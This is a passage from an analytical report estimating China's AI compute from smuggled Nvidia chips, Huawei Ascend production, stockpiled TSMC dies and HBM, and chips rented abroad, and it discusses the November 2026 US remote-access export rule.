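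In October 2023, the same two researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted smuggling effort. Their later median estimate for that year was eleven times as high. Smuggling may have grown faster than they expected, but the revision shows how much an informed guess can change once journalists start investigating.

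The other estimate comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a cumulative 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. For 2024, it takes the 140,000 chips from CNAS and counts each as one H100. For 2025, it adds 312,000 H100e from a similar simulation. Its 90% interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, adds together the low ends for the two years, and does the same with the high ends. News of the Super Micro charges alone raised the 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

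Epoch AI compares the three estimates by converting them into the same units:

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk, cumulative | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
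| Epoch AI, cumulative | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because the later ones use figures from the first. ChinaTalk has no 2024 estimate of its own, and Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and Grunewald, Fist and the ChinaTalk analyst, Aqib Zakaria, all gave feedback on the Epoch AI report. If the 2024 figure for sales per seller is too high, all three totals are probably too high. The diversion model is the most independent part because it is based largely on indictments, but its detection rate is so uncertain that the model would have been compatible with almost any of these totals.

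Epoch AI's cumulative estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips, but 47% higher in compute, measured in H100e. Much of the extra difference comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. An analyst therefore has to guess which chip models were smuggled as well as how many chips.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips, at about 460,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The high end of that interval is 1.4 times the low end. The median estimate for smuggled chips is almost the same, but the high end is seven times the low end. This is good evidence that smuggling is much harder to measure than legal sales, at least for public researchers.

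The controls made one part of the legal count easier. Nvidia sold the A100 all over the world, so ChinaTalk had to guess how many went to China, and those estimates are its least certain for legal purchases. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so an estimate of their total production is close to an estimate of Chinese purchases.

### What two sets of customs records show

Mirror trade data (two countries' records of the same trade) offer a check that does not depend on reporters, prosecutors or sellers. Smugglers have good reason to mislabel AI servers when exporting them, to avoid attention from local customs or Washington. Buyers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not enforce American export controls. Smuggling could therefore show up as Chinese imports that have no matching exports in the other country's records.

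Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI equates $2.5 billion of servers with about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the Malaysian gap would represent about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of the modelled total of 660,000. If Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, the gap would represent only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e.

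As the title of her analysis makes clear, Juniewicz presents the gap as consistent with smuggling rather than as proof of it. Records of perfectly legal trade disagree too, for several reasons:

- **Product codes.** Customs codes do not clearly separate AI servers from basic laptops, as the market research firm TrendForce notes, and graphics cards come under a different heading, for computer parts. If an exporter declares a shipment as parts and the importer declares it as servers, a gap appears in the server figures.
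- **Origin and destination.** Import statistics usually record where goods were made, and export statistics where they were sent. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore who sells it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- **Goods in transit.** Countries often leave goods that only pass through a port or a free-trade zone out of their export totals.
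- **Freight and timing.** Import values usually include shipping and insurance, and a server that leaves in December may arrive in January.

Freight and timing are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. The other three factors could explain much of it, especially since Malaysia has a legitimate electronics export industry. One test is whether the gap opened only after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023 and is much larger for servers than for other electronics. Ordinary differences in record-keeping would not usually produce that pattern.

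Two customs seizures are direct evidence that people mislabel AI servers in Malaysia. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers, worth S$16.7 million, that were declared as "computer components" and bound for elsewhere in Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Another shipment, worth US$12.2 million, was falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). False labels like these could produce the kind of gap that Juniewicz found, but the two seizures together are worth less than 1% of that gap, and both happened after the period she studied.

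Malaysia's government does not seem to have a better answer. It requires no licence to import AI chips and did not require a permit for American ones to leave until July 2025, according to Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. In November 2026 the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the chips that had entered the country had been re-exported.

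Even if smuggling explained the entire gap, the gap would not give a national total. It would miss chips that came through other countries and chips that smugglers mislabelled at both ends. It could also overlap with the public cases, so adding the two could count some chips twice.

### Tracing individual chips

The most concrete evidence comes from individual shipping and purchasing records, but it covers very few chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

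The universities' chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips, bringing the total C4ADS traced to about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, or roughly a thousand for every chip C4ADS traced.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would have missed shipments declared as something else. The purchasing records also covered only about six months. C4ADS would likely have traced only a small number of chips whether smugglers moved hundreds of thousands under false labels or far fewer than the models estimate, so its total can't show how large the trade is.

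The purchasing records identify the buyers, which the models cannot do. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. An intelligence analyst might find those 56 purchases more useful than a better estimate of the total, because one aim of the controls is to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military.

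## How well is China's own chip production known?

Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers may never appear in an American company's records, so outsiders depend heavily on what the makers publish. Cambricon states in its annual report how many chips it made and sold across all its product lines, and Epoch AI bases its estimate on those numbers. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, announces its chips' specifications and release dates years ahead. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the company admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. But analysts have to work out for themselves how many chips Huawei makes.

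### From wafers to chips

Most estimates begin with wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints many copies of Huawei's design on each wafer. Once cut out, each copy is called a die. The yield is the fraction of dies that work. Packaging firms then join working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make a finished chip. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each.

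A rough calculation for 2025 might look like this:

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers | 45,000 a month | 540,000 wafers a year |
| Share used for Ascend dies | 10% | 54,000 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 4.3 million dies |
| Yield | 30% | 1.3 million working dies |
| Dies per chip | 2 | 650,000 sets |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 520,000 chips |

The capacity figure comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It is an estimate for the end of 2025, so it overstates the average for the year. The 10% share is an assumption. About 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The bank Mizuho put SMIC's yield at about 30%, according to Wccftech, and Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

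Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, small errors compound. If capacity, share, yield and packaging yield are each 20% lower than assumed, Huawei makes about 210,000 chips. If each is 20% higher, it makes 1.07 million. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but analysts can't be sure of several of these inputs to within 20%.

Ascend's share of SMIC's wafers is probably the hardest figure to determine. Ascend dies compete for wafers with Cambricon's chips and with phone processors, which are smaller and, according to Patel and colleagues, more attractive business for SMIC. Cambricon was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to other customers to supply them. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity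 in Huawei's favour. If officials raised Ascend's share from 10% to 20%, the estimate would double, and outsiders might not know about the change.

Yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of small phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. At that density, the yield for the 910C's dies would be about 18%, and the calculation above would give 310,000 chips instead of 520,000.

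Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of only about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies, and on the same curve 35% would work. SMIC would get about three and a half times as many working dies from each wafer as it did with the 910C. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC produced could still be badly wrong about the number of chips without knowing which chip the wafers were for.

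### Memory as a second limit

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so analysts estimate how many chips Huawei's memory supply would support as well, and take the lower of the two figures. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, single-die 910B. But they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends, because they expected Huawei to run short of HBM.

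Each 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models and for running models on a large scale.

A year later Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Its figure has four parts:

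- 750,000 chips that use slower, non-HBM memory, based on a press report of Huawei's plans
- 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 chips that use HBM smuggled in 2026

The two analyses nearly agree about Chinese HBM, partly by luck, because the newer chip takes four stacks instead of eight. They differ mainly about the rest of the total, since half of Epoch's total consists of chips with a kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had ruled out. These chips are a version of the 950 that Huawei designed for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. A forecaster who judged CXMT's factories correctly but didn't foresee that design could still have missed half of Huawei's output.

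Epoch's estimate of 2026 chips with Chinese HBM also depends heavily on timing. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity for each year only at the end of that year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Those two assumptions, both reasonable, cut the estimate by a factor of four, from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

### How far apart are the published figures?

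Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave one of the US government's few public estimates in testimony to Congress on 12 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported his figure as just 200,000 Ascend chips. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000". He warned against taking comfort from the number, because China was catching up quickly.

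Nvidia told the government that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, a much higher estimate. Nvidia was lobbying for permission to sell its own chips in China, so it had an interest in making Huawei look strong, just as Commerce officials had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Its report, which The Wire China reviewed, contained no new modelling and relied on outside analysts, including SemiAnalysis, several Wall Street firms and a Washington think tank. Nvidia's own sales records had once covered nearly the whole Chinese market, but by 2025 the company was using outside estimates to tell Washington about its main Chinese competitor.

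Other estimates fall between these two for 2025, but the range for 2026 is wider:

| Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | 300,000–400,000 | None given |
| Bloomberg's sources (910C only) | About 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Mizuho | More than 700,000 | None given |
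| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Nvidia's report to the government | 1 million | None given |
| US officials, December 2025 (910C capacity) | None given | "A few million" |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million chips, a fivefold difference. For 2026 the highest figure is about ten times the lowest, although the lowest assumes that Huawei gets no foreign memory. If all the chips in the 2025 range were 910Cs, the difference between the highest and lowest figures would be more than 600,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

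The uncertainty matters much less for comparisons with American companies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would supply only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia's output that year. Officials can therefore be fairly confident that Huawei does not rival Nvidia, even though they don't know how much compute China has.

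McGuire said 800,000 was double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He also said SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 was 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. He may have mixed up the years, because that range is close to SemiAnalysis's 2026 forecast for production using only Chinese memory.

The most recent estimates for 2025 cluster around 800,000. But Epoch AI's sales data for Huawei combine figures from other analysts, so its 800,000 is probably not an independent check on SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

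The US government's figures are the hardest to reconcile. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that six months after Kessler's testimony, officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. This estimate reportedly helped persuade the White House to allow H200 sales. It implies at least a tenfold rise in a year, which a factory is unlikely to achieve, so at least one figure was probably wrong or measured something different. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the H200 decision. Kessler's prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) gave no new estimate of Huawei's output. The government may have better figures in secret, but its public ones don't suggest a settled view.

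### Dies, chips and systems

Some of the disagreement arises because some figures count chips and others count dies. According to the summary in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, the Bloomberg report in the table said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. Those numbers are compatible, since the 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, two each, and other models could use the rest. Reading 1.6 million as the number of chips would overstate Huawei's planned output.

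Large systems can create the opposite impression. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 910Cs, so 800,000 chips would fill only about 2,100 of them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer version of the government figure than Kessler did. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) described it as about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones. The figure is very unlikely to include phone processors, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones.

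Production estimates also depend on when chips are counted. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimated that SMIC and its partners took about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology. At that pace, most wafers that SMIC started in 2025 would have become finished chips in 2026, so one analyst could correctly count them as 2025 production and another as 2026 sales.

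These differences don't fully explain why the estimates disagree. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, more than twice the number implied by Bloomberg's sources for the same chip and year. Kessler's figure would make more sense if he counted only chips with dies made in China, because Huawei was also using a large stock of dies from Taiwan, but it isn't clear from his reported words whether he did.

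### The dies from TSMC

American export controls effectively bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. Huawei got around them by having another Chinese company, Sophgo, place the orders. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. The Wire China and the House committee both call these dies chips, but each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

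The scheme became known in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify their parts, found a TSMC die in a Huawei AI chip. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. TSMC had already made nearly three million dies during 2023 and 2024, so the halt came too late to prevent the stockpile.

A year later TechInsights reported that Huawei's newer chip, the 910C, had a TSMC processor and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean. The most important parts of Huawei's flagship product were therefore foreign, though some American officials had treated it as evidence of Chinese manufacturing strength.

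TSMC's order records correctly showed how many wafers it had sold, but wrongly identified Sophgo as their owner. Once investigators knew where to look, they could use those records to count the dies. This may be why estimates of the stock, between 2 and 3 million dies, are much closer together than estimates of SMIC's output. Outsiders have no comparable records from SMIC.

A teardown also can't show how many other chips contain the same parts. McGuire thinks the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C chips may have used TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues agree that Huawei would have made far fewer chips without its stock of TSMC dies, but they believe SMIC could produce dies in volume by 2025. If McGuire were right, Huawei's production should have fallen sharply as the stock ran out. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate suggests otherwise. Epoch expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC, with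 the chip's smaller dies making up for some of SMIC's poor yield.

### What did the American engineers know?

People who had worked inside SMIC's factories could settle many of these arguments, so the staff withdrawals that Triolo described could matter a good deal. The October 2022 rules caused these withdrawals by requiring "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Those who left included engineers who installed and serviced machines for American equipment makers.

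Such engineers would presumably have known how many machines a factory had, how heavily it used them and perhaps how many dies worked. They might also have known which processes were ready for volume production, which outsiders find hard to judge. Around the end of 2025, TrendForce still considered SMIC's N+2 the most advanced process in China with stable yields. By September 2026, Epoch AI described the next process, N+3, as in mass production. SMIC may have improved quickly, or one of the two assessments may have been wrong.

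But Triolo makes his claim in a single bullet point and gives no evidence of what the engineers knew or whom they told. He describes a loss of visibility for American firms and "key industry players", not for the government. The engineers reported to their employers, who had commercial reasons to protect their Chinese customers' secrets. Some companies may have briefed American officials or talked to analysts, but outsiders can't tell how often, so they can't tell how much information Washington lost.

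The engineers also left before SMIC was making Ascend dies in large numbers, so the information lost to the controls was mostly what they would have learned later. They might not have learned much even without the controls, because Huawei was already hiding its purchases from TSMC, and a Chinese factory working for Huawei would have had good reason to keep Americans away from those production lines.

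Some foreign companies have also stayed. Patel and colleagues report that Japanese equipment makers have gladly filled orders that American firms could not, and that many key suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China. The Japanese companies' staff may now know some of what American engineers once knew, and the US government could ask Japan's government for that information.

### Following memory and machines

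Exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China give an upper limit on how many chips Huawei could make. The December 2024 controls on HBM required full compliance about four weeks after they were announced. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total purchases at 13 million. At about eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs. Not all of the memory went to Huawei, though, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% did.

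This record is much better than any available for SMIC's dies, and the controls helped create it by concentrating so many purchases in a few weeks. It will soon be out of date, though. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026 and then depend on Chinese and smuggled memory.

Analysts use company accounts to estimate how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is smuggled into China. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month. Epoch treats revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM and converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte. If 80% of it goes to Huawei, an extra $100 million in revenue would mean enough memory for about 42,000 910C chips, before packaging losses. Revenue can also rise for other reasons, and Epoch calls its estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues exposed this route and believe it then closed in 2025, because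 both companies' revenue returned to normal. If so, any future smuggling would probably go through firms that don't publish monthly accounts.

Equipment sales show how fast China is building factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The spending matters because Huawei is building its own factories, which an estimate based only on SMIC's capacity would miss. But equipment purchases come before production and don't reveal yield.

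Sales figures can also suggest that China is adopting a particular technology. Huawei plans to stack dies in its AI chips from 2030, and the Dutch company Besi leads the market in machines that bond dies on top of one another. China's share of Besi's sales rose from roughly 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Epoch treats this as a noisy signal, since Besi's figures don't identify Huawei as the buyer. EV Group, which makes another important kind of bonding machine, is private and publishes no accounts.

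These records also have gaps. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, had agreed to a $252 million settlement over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies are also replacing foreign machines with their own. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026, and Huawei has set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. As Chinese factories buy more of their machines at home, foreign sales figures will cover less of their production capacity.

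## Who can see the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad?

Smuggled and Chinese-made chips mostly end up in China, but those that Chinese companies rent abroad stay outside China. A Chinese company can sign a contract with a data-centre operator in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, run them on the operator's Nvidia chips and download the results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves these rentals out of its totals for China, and if the operator is American, Nvidia records its sale of the chips as American.

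Unlike smuggling, remote access leaves an accurate record in the operators' bills. But those bills are private and spread across many companies, so how visible rented compute is depends mostly on who has to share them.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. An export meant sending someone hardware, software or technology, and a customer who only used a machine remotely received none of these.

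This left a large gap between buying and renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that narrowed the gap in November 2026, points out that a company headquartered in China already needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for a data centre in another country. It needed no licence to rent the same chips from somebody else. TechSpot noted that operators from other countries could legally buy the chips and sell access to Chinese customers.

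Renting was legal even when the chips were in the United States, according to Tan. BIS has little power there, because a sale to an American data centre is not an export. For chips going abroad, BIS could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licences, but it historically chose not to. The Biden administration took some steps in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the scheme.

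The government may consider some past rentals unlawful. Morrison Foerster warns that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

A few deals are public. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. If each chip has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, the two deals total about 43,000 H100e.

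ChinaTalk's estimate is more than twenty times as large, at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation assigns a range of possible sizes to each large cluster that Chinese companies are known to use abroad. The biggest source of variation is a cluster in Johor that Oracle, an American cloud company, provides for ByteDance. The simulation then adds ranges, based on tender documents and press reports, for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres. Finally, it multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

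On these figures, rentals make up 36% of China's total compute, more than any other single channel. ChinaTalk calls the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". The estimate's high end is three times its low end, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips. These widths depend on the ranges the analyst chose for the inputs, so the narrower one doesn't mean analysts know more about rentals. The multiplier for undiscovered rentals is as much of a guess as the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling model.

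*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets much wider bounds of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI labs leaves 11 million, and sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers lowers the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies would have to rent every commercially available chip in the world to reach that figure, so it is not a plausible estimate of how much they rent.

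King's lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. That best guess seems a little low, since reporters have probably missed some rentals, but press reports can also overstate current use by counting data centres that are not yet running. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher than King's lower bound. Both analyses rely on press reports, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

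Another way to estimate rentals is to subtract the compute China has at home from the total it needs. In a separate article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million that the first article found inside China leaves about 1 million for rentals. But the author considers the demand estimate the less precise of the two. If it were off by as much as 20%, rentals could be anywhere from about 400,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

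All these estimates also depend on what counts as a rented chip. According to Tan, many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, and counting those chips as Chinese compute is reasonable. Other customers rent by the hour, and the same chip might serve companies in Shanghai and São Paulo on the same day.

It can also be hard to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, names Alibaba as the main customer of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips appeared to be missing. A Megaspeed chip counts as rented if it is in a Malaysian data centre and as smuggled if it is in China.

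Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is possible, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Tan's account is more convincing, because the distance to China matters little for training if all the chips working on a model are in the same data centre.

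### What each party knows

| Party | Who the customer is | How much compute | What it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The account holder, who may be an intermediary | Exact hours and machines | Could monitor it, but generally says it does not |
| Owner of the building, if separate | Only the provider | Power drawn | No |
| Nvidia | The first buyer of the chips, and sometimes the renter | Chips sold | No |
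| Host government | Companies named on permits | Planned power supply | No |
| US government | No routine record before November 2026 | No routine record | Possibly, through intelligence |

Nvidia sometimes knows who is renting its chips because large projects need planning long before the chips arrive. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance worked with Nvidia through the provider Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk calls for the US government to make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips at Southeast Asian providers headquartered outside the United States.

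The host government can estimate a data centre's size from its electricity supply. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the server and the cooling, so a site with 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so converting power to H100 equivalents is less certain. A power permit also doesn't show whether the customers are Chinese.

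In many data centres, one company holds the permits while another knows who the customers are. Under co-location, a landlord provides space, power and cooling for servers that belong to somebody else. Tan cites a forecast that the co-location market will grow 42% faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. Some of the providers are Chinese. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The US government would find it much harder to get billing records from these companies than from Oracle.

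### Large American providers and small regional ones

American courts and agencies can obtain records from large American cloud companies, and a few of these companies dominate the market. King estimates that cloud providers headquartered in the US have about 80% of the world's AI compute, though this figure seems to include some unidentified buyers and may be too high. If the government required these companies to report their Chinese customers, it could eliminate much of the guesswork. A report from Oracle alone could presumably resolve the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model.

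ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King was not aware of any provider that shared that figure with the US government.

A large provider's records may also name the wrong customer. 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* describes how Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 to use A100s and H100s on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. The sum was less than Chinese universities have paid for a single restricted chip, so Amazon would have had little commercial reason to look into the account.

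Smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are harder to study. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part of the market. Its analyst had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking for access, but could not tell how many neoclouds agreed. Public advertising is of little help, because a provider may have sold all its capacity to one customer. Nanos and colleagues, who review cloud providers for SemiAnalysis, could not get access to test Megaspeed's service.

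Resellers make it even harder to see who is using the chips. If a Malaysian operator leases machines to a Singaporean firm, which rents them to a start-up in Hong Kong, each company may know only the next one in the chain, and the operator can truthfully say that its customer is Singaporean.

### Is rented compute easier to trace and cut off?

Supporters of cloud access argue that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them. A provider can close a customer's account, but Nvidia can't recall a chip from a data centre in Shenzhen. Tan describes cloud restrictions as a measure that Washington could impose quickly, but only once, if Chinese AI became more threatening, so leaving access open for now preserves that option.

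Tan also describes how customers could avoid detection. They could spread their work over several data centres to hide its total size, use shell companies to hide who owns the account, and use virtual private networks to hide where they connect from.

These methods probably work much better for small customers than for large ones. Shenzhen University could easily hide behind a reseller. A company that wants 15,000 B200s in one place has to negotiate a contract worth more than a billion dollars, and the provider will want to know who will pay. Splitting a large training run between distant sites also makes it slower and more difficult. Because a few large deals seem to account for much of the compute, a determined regulator could probably trace most of it, even if many small users went undetected. But a provider that knows its customer is Chinese has no reason to tell the US government unless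 the law requires it.

### Early attempts to create a record

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The checks would not have covered an independent Malaysian operator with its own chips. The proposal had still not taken effect in spring 2026, when ChinaTalk called on Congress or the Commerce Department to implement it.

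The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act of 2024 as part of a larger package on China, but the bill stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised version. It would define remote access as an export, which would let BIS regulate rentals from data centres both abroad and in the United States. The bill would produce no data until BIS wrote rules under it. According to Tan, providers would then have to check their customers and could face civil or criminal penalties.

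BIS has also imposed a smaller requirement on chips it allows into China. The H200 licence terms in the Federal Register require buyers to screen remote users.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule mainly regulates the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and BIS decides applications case by case.

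The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure of computing speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia would be more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan about 50 times.

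Operators, like exporters, have duties. If a data centre starts supplying that much compute to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips must get a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027. Operators and exporters must also investigate their customers, including their indirect owners.

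The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil applies regardless of who will use them. Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned buyers must report their shipments monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Those reports should give BIS a much better count of the chips that American companies put in the five countries. They are less likely to identify the renters, because an exporter often cannot know who will use the chips later. BIS will depend on operators' licence applications to identify them.

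The rule's licence requirement also has a large exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and is one of the biggest renters of AI chips abroad. Whether its data centres need a licence may therefore depend on what it does with the chips, which is what outsiders know least about. A provider that does not monitor its customers' work may have to rely on what ByteDance tells it.

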